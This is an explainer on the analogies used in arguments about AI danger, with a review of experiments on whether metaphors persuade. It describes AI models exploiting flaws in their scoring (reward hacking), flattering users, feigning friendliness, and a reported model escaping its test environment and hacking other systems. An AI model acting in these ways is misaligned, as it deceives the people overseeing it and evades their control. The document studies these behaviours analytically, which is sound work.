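Developers train AI systems partly by giving them tasks and scoring the results. Training makes behavior that scores well more likely, so if the scoring has a flaw, the system can learn to exploit it instead of doing the task. Similarly, if a school looks only at exam marks and sets the same questions every year, some pupils will learn the subject and others will memorize the answers, and their marks will look the same. The school can tell them apart by asking a question they haven't seen. Unlike a pupil, an AI system may take the shortcut without any awareness that it is cheating, and even when it could do the work properly. When a company says its system scored 95% on a safety test, a useful question is how the system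 did on tests that nobody used in training.

The comparison fails in at least three ways. For example, a pupil who cheats usually knows what the teacher wanted, whereas training can produce the same behavior in an AI system without any intention to deceive. Without the correction in the last paragraph, the word "cheating" may lead legislators to blame the system as if it had meant to deceive.

A model may also make many thousands of attempts, while a pupil takes an exam once or twice, so training can expose a flaw that no pupil would notice. Developers therefore have to expect more flaws after the first, although repairing one bad question might be enough for a school.

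Pupils usually memorize answers because they find the subject hard, but a model may exploit a flaw in its scoring even when it is fully able to do the task, because that scores higher. For policy, this is the most important limit of the analogy.

The explainer can therefore check understanding by asking whether the problem would go away if the company built a more capable model. It might not, because a more capable model may also be better at finding flaws, and training will still strengthen whatever scores well. A legislator who sees this has understood the explanation. Someone reasoning only from the school analogy would probably say yes, since bright pupils have less need to memorize. If most of the audience says yes, the explainer should drop the analogy and go over how the scoring works again.

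## The comparisons used in the dispute over AI danger

People who argue about whether AI is dangerous often start from a technical claim, such as "training doesn't reliably give a system the goal its developers had in mind", and then look for a familiar case in which something similar happened. The newsletter AI Humanist calls the result "dueling analogies". A familiar case makes the claim vivid, but it also suggests an outcome, good or bad, that the claim itself doesn't imply.

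One way to separate an argument from its appeal is to restate it without the analogy. If a reason remains, people can check it against what they know about AI.

### Evolution and the taste for sugar

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). One of their main arguments compares training an AI with human evolution.

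Natural selection favored genes that got copied, but it didn't produce people whose main aim is to copy their genes. *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the book's website, begins with squirrels, which bury nuts from instinct, without any plan to survive the winter and have offspring. Such a plan would need a brain that understands winter, food and mating, and squirrels had to get through the winter long before they could have evolved one. Similarly, a liking for sweet things was much easier to evolve than a concept of nutrition.

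Sweetness was a good proxy for nutrition while sugar was scarce. Now that people can buy ice cream, eating only what tastes best is bad for them. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) paraphrases the argument with two more examples that would have been hard to predict: the sweetener sucralose and sex with contraception.

| Evolution | AI training |
|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to improve its score |
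| Passing on genes | Scoring well in training |
| Liking sweet food, wanting sex | Whatever drives the model acquires |
| Sweeteners and contraception | Options the model didn't have in training |
| People who choose to have no children | An AI that pursues something its developers never wanted |

The argument does not depend on the squirrel comparison. Training rewards behavior, and different goals can lead to the same behavior. Suppose people rate a model's answers to 1,000 questions. For 980 of them, the most helpful answer is also the most pleasing. For the other 20, the raters prefer the pleasing answer 12 times and the helpful one 8 times. A model that aims to please gets 992 good ratings and a model that aims to help gets 988, so training slightly favors the wrong goal. These numbers are invented, but Yudkowsky and Soares think something similar explains why chatbots have flattered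 users, even some who were losing touch with reality.

The comparison with human evolution is a good reason to expect some mismatch between what developers want and what they get. Yudkowsky and Soares go much further, concluding that a superintelligent AI would pursue something that looks pointless to us and that human extinction would be a side effect. Their conclusion also requires that the mismatch be large, that developers fail to notice or correct it, and that the AI become powerful enough that nobody can undo the mistake. Evolution is little help in judging whether developers would notice and correct the mismatch, because nobody was watching early humans and trying to correct them.

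The 2026 blog post *The evolution argument sucks* accepts only a weak version of the argument, that a process that selects for one thing can produce something with other goals. It denies that humans are a clear case of failure, since most people want there to be future generations like themselves. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* goes further and counts human intelligence as a huge evolutionary success because there are now so many humans. A commenter on the 2026 post replied that people have far more babies than chance would produce but far fewer than they could.

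Both descriptions of humanity are accurate, and the choice between them depends on what developers are worried about. The world's population of eight billion is an encouraging precedent if they only want good results on average, but contraception is a fair warning if they want an AI to keep pursuing the intended goal after it finds an easier way to satisfy its drives.

### Pope's objection

The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks evolution is the wrong thing to compare AI training to. Evolution shapes minds indirectly, by changing genes that build a brain with a reward system, and the brain then learns from experience. AI training changes the connections in the model itself, so it is more like the learning a person does during one lifetime. A child who has happy experiences with dogs usually grows up to like dogs, which is a much closer link between reward and values than the one between gene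 copying and a liking for ice cream.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, adds that each modern person is like a fresh training run in machine learning, rather than an ancient person in a new environment. If so, we can learn little from comparing ancient and modern behavior about how a trained model will act in situations that were absent from its training. The argument works better for some tastes than for others. Newborn babies already prefer sweet liquids, so a love of ice cream depends partly on a preference that evolution produced and modern life didn't retrain.

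The comparison with learning within a lifetime isn't entirely reassuring either. Most people would refuse a machine that gave them constant pleasure if using it meant killing a relative, because they have come to care about their relatives and no longer simply want whatever their brains reward. This is reassuring if an AI has learned to care about the right things, but a problem if it hasn't.

The "sharp left turn" in Pope's title is a second argument from evolution. Human abilities grew slowly for a very long time and then shot up within a few thousand years, so AI abilities might do the same, too fast for safety methods to keep up. Pope explains the human jump this way:

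1. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning disappears when it dies. Only genetic changes reach the next generation.
2. A brain that makes two small updates a second makes about 1.2 billion in 20 years. Evolution makes one update in that time.
3. Humans began to pass on what they learned through culture. Even if only a ten-thousandth of it survived, culture would advance roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes.

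AI developers don't run billions of steps of learning and then throw the result away, so AI has no such bottleneck to escape. Pope compares drawing lessons from evolution on this point to drawing them from a car company whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Those explosions give other carmakers no reason to worry that cars in general tend to explode. Pope does think AI progress could accelerate quickly if AI systems took over AI research, but this would happen through a different mechanism, which people can study directly.

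The account of human history is slightly oversimplified, because chimpanzees, whales and some birds also learn from one another. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, also objects to the logic. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he argues that Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from past cases, since nearly every past case has causes of its own. Pope replied in a comment on the post that he was rejecting two specific uses of evolution. The first is as evidence of a coming jump in AI abilities, and the second is as a guide to other parts of AI development once the first use has failed.

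Pope's rule is close to Bartha's second requirement, that no known difference may break the link between cause and outcome. It is a sound rule when people know the cause and know that the new case lacks it, but Mowshowitz is right that they seldom know this much. In the comparison with the electrification of factories, for example, some links fail for AI and others seem to hold.

### When the differences make things worse

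Yudkowsky and Soares agree that evolution and gradient descent differ a lot, but think some of the differences give more reason to worry about AI. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, also on the book's website, points out that natural selection had to fit the instructions for a human into about 3 billion DNA letters. Each letter is one of four, so it takes two bits to record, and the total is 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

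The human genome was too small to hold a complete guide to when lying is safe. Our ancestors needed to look like good friends, and the simplest genetic route to that was often to be good friends. Gradient descent directly adjusts billions or trillions of numbers in a model, so the model has room for a great many ways to sound friendly and might learn them without becoming a friend to anyone.

This is a serious point about AI, but it also weakens the original comparison. If gradient descent is so different from evolution that human kindness is no reason to expect kind machines, then human disloyalty to our genes is also a weaker reason to expect disloyal machines. The page recommends care with biological analogies and says that a general analogy between AI and animals would have been "a stretch at best" even in early 2023.

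*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* proposes dogs. Breeders choose which animals have puppies, much as developers choose what to reward, and over thousands of years they have made dogs friendlier to people and less easily stressed than wolves. Most breeds rarely attack anyone unprompted. The comparisons now differ in two ways that matter:

| Process | What it changes | Who decides what to reward |
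|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genes, which build a brain | Nobody |
| Selective breeding | Genes, which build a brain | Breeders |
| Learning in one lifetime | Connections in the brain | Mostly an inherited reward system |
| AI training | Connections in the model | Developers |

None of the first three comparisons matches AI training in both the kind of control involved and how directly it acts on the brain. Breeders have a kind of control similar to that of AI developers, but they work through genes. Lifetime learning changes the brain directly, but parents have limited control over what a child finds rewarding.

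Dog breeding also shows how control can go wrong. Breeders who wanted flat faces got pugs that struggle to breathe. The post on selective breeding presents a hopeful view of AI, but also describes a scenario in which superintelligent dogs replace humanity with owners who play with them more. It concludes that arguing over analogies cannot replace studying trained models, which sometimes behave like none of these animals. For instance, training a model to misbehave in one narrow way can make it misbehave in many others.

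### Measuring how far training carries over

*The evolution argument sucks* uses wars to make a similar point. Someone who knows nothing about a coming war could estimate its casualties from the average of all past wars, but almost any facts about that war would be a better guide. The post accepts that evolution may have been a reasonable source of evidence about AI in 2005, but researchers can now train a model toward a goal and test what it does in other situations.

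Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published results on both sides. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehavior then fell to about zero on a test in which they faced fictional dilemmas themselves. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs also helped, as did training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why. But a model trained directly on cases like those in the test improved on that test and not in separate audits.

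Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how the company's models work internally, was less encouraging. In its *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

These findings are compatible, because whether good behavior spreads seems to depend on what the training teaches. A model that has practiced giving reasons may apply them in a new situation, while one that has practiced passing a test may learn little else. Nobody could have learned this from the comparison with squirrels. The evidence also makes it hard to argue either that training for one goal tells us nothing about the goals a model will end up with, or that developers simply get what they train for.

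The experiments don't show how a model would behave if it were far more capable, or if it knew that humans could no longer correct it. Yudkowsky and Soares worry mainly about those cases, and people on both sides still rely on analogies to think about them.

### Gorillas, aliens and a country of geniuses

The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls another comparison the "gorilla problem". Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people decide, because people are more intelligent. The comparison puts AI in the position of people, and people in the position of gorillas. The intended conclusion is that we could lose control of our future by making something more intelligent than we are.

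*The Selfish Machine*, an essay that shares its title with a paper by Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, objects that natural selection shaped both humans and gorillas. It rewarded animals that competed for food, mates and territory, and an AI need not have gone through anything similar. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry adds that a chatbot in use gains nothing from deception, because its success doesn't decide whether it gets copied. That isn't quite true of a whole line of products, because companies keep and extend the models that customers like. A model that flatters people could therefore have more successors than one that doesn't.

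The objection also doesn't refute all of the gorilla comparison. People have harmed gorillas mostly by clearing forests for farms and mines, without any wish to dominate them. An AI could similarly harm people just by pursuing something they need. The evolution argument was meant to establish whether an AI would have such a goal, and the gorilla comparison can't establish that. The comparison is also limited because gorillas had no influence over how humans turned out, whereas people decide how to train AI.

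Some comparisons with aliens stress how strange an AI's mind might be. Yudkowsky and Soares describe current models as "alien actresses" that have learned to predict human text, and point out that one can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell uses aliens to make a point about urgency. He imagines an alien civilization emailing humanity that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity replying that it is out of the office.

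Each use of the alien analogy has a different limit. AI systems learned almost everything they know from human writing, and we can inspect and retrain them, so they may be less strange than real aliens and easier to influence. They are also arriving gradually, which gives us time to study each one, whereas aliens would arrive all at once. Boudry and Friederich add that aliens probably evolved, as we did, and so might well be as selfish and hungry for power as we are, while the optimists' main argument is that AI doesn't have to be.

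Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers the comparison "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", from *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), his essay about AI's possible benefits. The geniuses are millions of copies of one model, each better than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working many times faster than a person. Amodei concluded that AI might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) uses the same comparison to describe a security threat, in which a government has to guess the intentions of the country's 50 million inhabitants.

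The main problem with the hopeful version is that research needs more than cleverness. Suppose thinking takes 80% of a project's time and waiting for experiments takes the other 20%. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the project takes 0.8/100 + 0.2 = 0.208 of its old time, so it goes only 4.8 times as fast. Amodei accepts this kind of limit, which is one reason the 2024 forecast is for a tenfold speed-up rather than a thousandfold one.

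The word "country" is misleading in both versions. Fifty million people would disagree and notice one another's mistakes, but copies of one model tend to share blind spots. A country also has its own interests, and part of the dispute is whether the copies would have any.

### AI as a normal technology

Comparisons can also make AI seem less alarming. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compares AI with electricity. In a passage that the Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes, they complain that utopians and pessimists both treat AI as "akin to a separate species". A technology that is "normal" in their sense can still change almost everything, as electricity did.

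*AI as Normal Technology* makes the technical claim that a technology spreads in stages, each at its own speed. In Narayanan's slides for the paper, the stages run from invention through innovation to diffusion. For example, researchers invent language models, companies turn them into code editors, some people start making simple apps with the editors, and eventually habits and organizations adapt. A high test score shows progress in the first stage but is little evidence of whether a product is useful.

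*AI as Normal Technology* therefore concludes that AI's effects will take decades, as those of factory electrification did, and that society will have time to adjust. It also argues that policymakers should aim for resilience, which means limiting the damage when things go wrong, whatever the cause. The essay's outline, which Stephens quotes in a post of the same title, dismisses superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

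The stated reason for the first conclusion is that organizations change slowly. But slow adoption limits the average effect of a technology, and people who fear AI mostly worry about the worst case. A dangerous model could escape control, or malicious people could get hold of it, while most offices were still learning to use the previous one. The case for resilience is stronger because it doesn't depend on timing. For example, backups of important data are useful whether a disaster comes from an AI, a criminal or a storm.

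*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, covers much of the same ground as an earlier rebuttal by the blogger Scott Alexander. It suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may explain the essay's appeal, but it isn't evidence against the argument, and one could say much the same about people who enjoy stories of doom.

A reviewer in Jotwell, a journal in which law professors recommend reading to one another, praises the label as a potential catchphrase. The reviewer expects people to misinterpret it but thinks this could be constructive. Someone who has only heard the phrase may take it to mean that AI needs no new laws, but the reviewer points out that the essay's argument doesn't extend to laws against harms that AI already causes or soon will, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

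### Libraries, markets and bureaucracies

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, a group of social and computer scientists, think electricity is the wrong comparison too. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), they compare AI models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all help people use what other people know. Their best example is a market price, which summarizes vast numbers of facts about what people want and what things cost to make. A buyer can act on the price without knowing any of those facts. A language model similarly summarizes what millions of people have written, so someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is drawing on thousands of earlier job applicants.

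The earlier technologies to which AI is compared suggest practical questions about it. New cultural technologies have always set the people who produce information against those who distribute it, since each side profits if the other works cheaply. Writers and AI companies are now in that conflict. Summaries also leave things out. Before 2008, central banks watched a few important figures and paid little attention to housing, where the financial crisis began. Societies also had to create institutions to keep these technologies in check, such as libel law for print and deposit insurance for banks.

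Farrell and colleagues also argue that large models aren't intelligent agents, any more than library catalogs are, and that talk of superintelligence distracts from real problems. Shalizi (2025), one of the four, calls language models "a new form of information retrieval". Farrell and Shalizi (2026) still hold this view in *AI as Social Technology*. In a passage of the essay reproduced on oook.info, they call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

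The comparison with a library catalog is weakest where it implies that large models aren't agents. AI systems now plan a week of work, send emails and prove new theorems, and a catalog does none of these. The 2025 article accepted that other kinds of AI might one day be agents but assumed that large models would not, and developers have since built agents out of large models.

Farrell and colleagues describe language models as statistical models of text. Scott Alexander attacks the reasoning behind this description in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He replies that evolution optimized people for survival and reproduction, and that the brain learns partly by predicting what it will sense next, yet nobody thinks either fact determines what a person can think about. How a system learned doesn't tell us everything about what it does. This is a fair reply to the claim that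 a model "only predicts text", but it doesn't show that a model has goals of its own.

A technology also doesn't need a mind to be dangerous. Markets have no wishes and nobody intended the financial crisis, but millions of people lost their homes. Someone could therefore accept everything Farrell and colleagues say about markets and still worry about losing control of AI. They themselves say that AI's potential impact is greater if it is a cultural technology, since print and markets helped to transform the world in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

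### The rocket that nobody can aim

Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018) is a dialogue set in a world that has powerful rockets but no Newtonian physics. Alfonso has heard people worry that evil spirits will take over the rockets. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, explains that her problem is instead that nobody knows which way to point a rocket to reach the Moon. The dialogue is unusual because it doesn't argue that AI is dangerous.

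Alfonso suggests pointing the rocket at the Moon and steering along the way. Beth's colleagues are trying to work out how to fire a cannonball fast enough to circle an imaginary, airless Earth forever. Alfonso finds this silly, since real rockets fly through air and nobody wants to send a cannonball round the Earth. Readers who know about orbits can see that Beth is right. People who can't solve the simple case don't yet understand the real one, and better engines won't give them that understanding.

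| Rocket dialogue | AI research |
|---|---|
| A more powerful rocket | A more capable AI |
| Reaching the Moon | Doing what the developers intended |
| The cannonball on an airless Earth | Simplified mathematical problems about ideal reasoners |
| Fear of evil spirits | Fear that AI will turn evil |

The dialogue conveys well what it is like to lack a basic concept, and it explains why MIRI spent years on mathematics that seemed to have little to do with real AI systems. But it gives no reason to think that AI research lacks such a concept, because Yudkowsky made up a world in which rocketry lacks one. A reader can understand Beth's point and still think that AI developers know roughly where they are aiming. Yudkowsky also doesn't try to show in the dialogue that missing the target would be a disaster, which needs a separate argument.

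Space travel is a convenient comparison for this purpose because the theory came first. Newton described the orbiting cannonball more than two centuries before anyone launched a satellite. By contrast, engineers ran steam engines for about a hundred years, improving them mostly by trial and error, before physicists could explain what limited their efficiency. Neural networks have so far developed more like steam engines, and the experiments on Claude are part of the same tradition.

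Boilers also exploded and killed people throughout that period, and engineers learned from the wreckage. Yudkowsky believes that the first serious failure of a superintelligent AI would leave nobody to learn from it. If he is right, trial and error won't be enough, but we can't find out whether he is right by comparing AI to rockets or steam engines.

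## What experiments show about persuasion

Advocates on both sides of the AI dispute use comparisons partly because they expect them to change minds. Researchers have tested whether comparisons do this, mostly on subjects other than AI. Many of the AI tests also changed the topic, facts or length of the message, so it is hard to tell what effect the comparison itself had.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

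The best-known experiments are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a fictional city called Addison. Half the copies described crime as a wild beast preying on the city and lurking in every neighborhood, while the other half described it as a virus infecting the city and plaguing every neighborhood. The crime figures were the same in both versions.

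The students then wrote down what Addison should do. Of those who had read about a beast, 74% mainly suggested enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56% of those who had read about a virus. The others mostly suggested social reforms such as better schools. We would expect this difference from how people respond to the literal threats. When the researchers asked 28 other people how to deal with a real beast or a real virus in a city, the respondents wanted to hunt the beast, but to find the source of the virus and stop it spreading.

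Few students noticed the metaphor's influence. When asked which part of the report had affected them most, only 15 pointed to the metaphor, and the vast majority chose the statistics. A second experiment changed only one word ("Crime is a beast" or "Crime is a virus") and still found a gap of 71% to 54%.

The words "beast" and "virus" had no effect when they weren't used as metaphors for crime. In a third experiment, people gave a synonym for one of the words and then read a report that contained neither. About 64% of each group suggested enforcement. The position of the metaphor also seemed to matter. It affected which aspect of crime people wanted to investigate when it came in the first sentence, but not when it came in the last. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that people interpret the facts that follow a metaphor in a way that fits it.

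*Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) describes later experiments in which the metaphor still influenced people when they chose from a list of policies instead of thinking up their own.

### Four failed replications

These experiments compared two metaphors, so they couldn't show whether either worked better than plain language. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) added a version that simply called crime "a problem". They also wrote versions without other phrases that might extend the metaphor, such as the city's weakened "defense systems".

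The metaphor made no difference in any of the four experiments. The first three had only about 250 people each, too few to rule out a small effect, so the researchers analyzed answers from 1,026 people in the fourth. Each person ranked five policies, and the researchers counted how many of the top two involved enforcement. The average was 1.05 for people who read the beast metaphor, 1.09 for those who read the virus metaphor and 1.10 for those who read the plain word "problem".

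Reading about crime at all did seem to matter. In two of the experiments, people ranked the policies before and after reading. In the American one, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15, with about the same increase whichever version people read. Part of that rise may come from a difference between the questions, since the first was about the country's top ten cities and the second was about Addison, where crime was getting worse.

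Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, replied that public opinion on crime had shifted. In two new experiments, they again found that people who read a description of crime as a beast leaned more toward enforcement. A shift in opinion could hide a real effect, for example if nearly everyone had come to prefer the same policy. But defenders of any theory could explain away a failed replication in this way. The best way to settle this would be for a team with no stake in the result to repeat the new experiments, following a plan published in advance.

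Metaphors seem to persuade slightly better than literal language on average. In *Evaluating the Influence of Metaphor in News on Foreign-Policy Support*, Ahrens, Burgers and Zhong (2022) cite three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, and describe the effects as small and varied. Some metaphors made no difference, and some made a text less persuasive. Christian Burgers worked on both the failed replications and one of these meta-analyses, so at least one of the skeptics accepts that metaphors can have an effect.

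Ahrens and colleagues also ran their own experiments, which come closer to isolating the effect of the metaphor. They wrote a fictional newspaper article in favor of sending United Nations troops to a conflict. One version warned that the whole region would be "trapped" in war, a second used the less familiar metaphor "entangled", and a third used the literal word "involved". A few other phrases varied in the same way, and the rest of the article stayed the same.

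In the first experiment, readers of the less familiar metaphors rated the article higher for qualities such as clarity and accuracy than readers of the literal version (5.63 against 5.28 out of 7). But they understood it no better, as both groups answered about 80% of the questions about its content correctly. A metaphor can apparently make a text seem clearer without helping readers understand it, which is a good reason to test understanding directly. The effect on support for sending troops was indirect and depended on the length of the article.

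### Pandora's box without the box

Many studies of persuasion test frames instead of metaphors. A *frame* presents an issue so that some features, causes and remedies are more prominent than others, and it doesn't have to contain a comparison. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested two frames that often appear in news about AI. They called one "social progress" and the other "Pandora's box", after the container in Greek myth that released the world's troubles.

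In March 2020, 1,936 American adults read a one-sentence definition of AI. One group then read that AI can make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, and a second that it brings many dangers and could end humanity. A third group read both claims and a fourth read neither. Everyone answered questions about developing, funding and banning AI, which the researchers combined into a score from 0 (opposed to AI) to 4 (in favor).

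| Text after the definition | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Social progress | 2.59 |
| Both | 2.55 |
| Neither | 2.50 |
| Pandora's box | 2.41 |

Only the difference between the top and bottom rows was statistically significant. The reported effect size was a Cohen's d of 0.17, so the groups' averages differed by about a sixth of the typical spread of answers within each group. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read about progress would be more favorable about 55% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect.

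Participants also saw different pictures, which had no clear effect on their own but did in combination with the text. Support was highest (2.70) among people who read about progress and saw the voice assistants Alexa and Siri, and lowest (2.22) among those who read about danger and saw killer machines from films.

The researchers named the second frame after Pandora's box, but the phrase never appeared in the text participants read, so the study tested a hopeful claim and a frightening one rather than the analogy itself. Still, a single sentence about the end of humanity had little effect compared with no message, so one well-chosen metaphor probably won't have a large effect either.

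### Echoes and amplifiers

A larger project by the FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that advises campaigners on communication, did test metaphors for AI. The institute wanted to find ways to explain that AI can repeat society's biases and to build support for regulation. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on research with 8,255 people.

FrameWorks began by trying out seven metaphors in 50 short interviews in December 2022:

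| Metaphor | Point of the comparison |
|---|---|
| Amplifier | AI turns up the volume of any bias in its data |
| Steroids | AI strengthens patterns in the data, with side effects |
| Telescope | AI magnifies bias and can distort the picture |
| Film plot | AI predicts from familiar patterns, like a viewer who spots the villain by his looks |
| Credit score | AI judges people from records that may reflect past discrimination |
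| Rigged game | The rules favor particular winners from the start |
| Router saw | A small mistake in the setup sends the cut further and further off course |

The amplifier was the only one of the seven metaphors tested in the surveys as a way of explaining how AI works. The first survey, of 1,557 people, tested it alongside a new metaphor, "shred", in which AI tears data into shreds and tapes them back together by the rules of an algorithm. A later survey added "echo". FrameWorks Institute recommended "echo" for explaining how AI repeats society's biases and "amplify" for explaining how it spreads them, and left out "shred". It also advised campaigners who use "echo" to explain that the data often favor people who already have power.

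The published results for these two metaphors are modest. FrameWorks compared each group with people who had read nothing:

| Text | Statement | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Amplify | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |
| Amplify | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6% (borderline) |
| Echo | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75% (not significant) |
| Echo with a point about power | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |

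Comparing people who read a metaphor with people who read nothing can't separate the metaphor's effect from that of the explanation around it. In the first survey, people in the "amplify" groups read that AI can't recognize or correct biased data, and that biased data lead to biased results. They then said whether they agreed that "AI processes ignore biased data". An attentive reader could answer that from the text even without the word "amplify".

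The echo results are consistent with this. The metaphor alone had no significant effect, and the larger change came in the group that also read about power. That group's text contained an extra claim, which may have caused the larger change. In another survey, people read a plain explanation that AI is only as good as its data. Their answers changed by roughly 3% to 7%, about as much as with the metaphors.

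FrameWorks already has the data for a better comparison. In the third survey, the basic "echo" text said AI often echoes society's biases, and the nearly identical "amplify" text said it often amplifies them. A third text explained the role of human bias in AI without either metaphor. Comparing the groups that read these three texts would show much more about the metaphors than comparing each group with people who read nothing.

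The number of comparisons is another problem. FrameWorks tested 32 texts in its three surveys and asked about at least five subjects, which makes at least 160 possible comparisons. It counted a result as significant if there was less than a 5% chance of getting one like it by luck, so about eight of 160 comparisons would pass even if none of the texts had any effect. Each group also had only about 225 people, too few to reliably detect a difference as small as the one Bingaman and colleagues found. Some of the published effects could therefore be luck, and the real ones may be smaller than reported.

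The surveys asked about support for regulation, but the four graphs in the methods supplement show only changes in what people believed about AI, such as whether it is biased. People who accept that AI is biased can still oppose a new law.

The research is also older than its publication date suggests, as fieldwork ran from 2022 to 2024. FrameWorks dates all three surveys to between July 2022 and March 2023, but also says they drew on group discussions held in August 2023, so at least one of those dates must be wrong. Either way, most participants had little or no experience of the AI agents people use now. The surveys treated "AI does not need human input" as a misconception, but that claim is less clearly wrong for a system that can work alone for a day.

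FrameWorks Institute's *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a toolkit for campaigners published in August, still recommends both the echo and amplifier metaphors. It suggests saying that AI "acts like an amplifier" and "turns up the volume" of bias. This wording is closer to the version from the 2022 interviews than to the survey texts, which used only the verb "amplify". The two metaphors also conflict, because an echo is fainter than the original sound and an amplified sound is louder. FrameWorks suggests combining them by saying that wider use of AI makes the echo louder.

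### Messages about AI danger

Several studies have tested messages about the dangers of AI. The studies are useful to campaigners, but none isolates the effect of an analogy.

In an informal poll, about 570 Americans estimated the chance that very advanced AI would wipe out humanity or leave it with little power. Each then read one of eleven arguments and gave a new estimate. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. In an earlier round, the pollsters listed counterarguments below each argument, and three times as many people lowered their estimate as raised it.

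One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. It came third for how compelling people found it, but third from last for raising their estimates of extinction risk. People can evidently call an argument compelling without seeing it as a reason to fear extinction, so researchers shouldn't rely only on asking how compelling an argument is. An appeal to expert opinion did worst, perhaps because it gave the experts' estimate as about 5%, lower than many participants' own.

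In the poll, an argument that AI would be like a second intelligent species, which resembles the gorilla comparison, raised estimates less than arguments about people misusing AI did. But the arguments made different claims, so the poll can't show whether the comparison helped or hurt.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper by the Seismic Foundation and its partners, tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Participants saw the messages four at a time and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about human extinction came last.

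This method ranks messages against each other, so one must come last even if they all work. It also doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind or signed anything. In focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected that worry with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The top-ranked theme may therefore be less useful to a campaign than it looks.

Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. Mental health scored low mostly because of one message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme would have scored about average.

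In another study, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read a short story about a risk from AI, such as deepfakes or chemical weapons. Some stories described one victim, and others gave statistics about the same risk. Every story increased concern, but those with a single victim increased it more, apparently because readers found them more vivid. Of these studies, this one comes closest to isolating the effect of presentation, because the risk stayed the same while the presentation changed. The stories weren't analogies, but analogies can be vivid too, so the result is only a reason to expect vivid analogies to work similarly.

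In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, followed by a discussion that included counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports answers from 89 people who filled in a survey both before and after the whole event. Their average estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with 29 people raising their estimate, 6 lowering it and 54 keeping it the same.

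The effect was larger among people new to the subject. Nine of the 15 who had heard only a little about it raised their estimate, while none of the ten self-described experts did. But the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, there was no comparison group, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who is also an author of the study. About 180 people attended, and those who disliked the talk may have been less likely to fill in the second survey. Even if the event changed minds, an hour of talk and discussion contains too many arguments and comparisons to tell which ones mattered.

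*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups that Engagious, a message-testing firm, ran in July and August. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they are reacting. The first script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because the heads of AI companies do. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

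Before the second round, news broke that an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the incident and says this had a "sizable persuasive effect". Its summary doesn't include scores or the number of participants. The second script also differed in other ways, including an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction. The effect is plausible because a real case is stronger evidence than an analogy that something can happen, but confirming it would require a test that changed nothing else.

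The incident also prompted participants to mention films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*. Campaigners don't fully control which comparisons people have in mind, and a message can revive an old one that the campaigners would rather avoid.

### The metaphors people already have

For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked about 12,000 Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like..." in their own words between May 2023 and August 2024. The researchers used software to group similar answers, then merged the groups into 20 common metaphors. The most frequent were a tool and a brain, at about 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9%. Only 0.5% of people compared AI to a thief.

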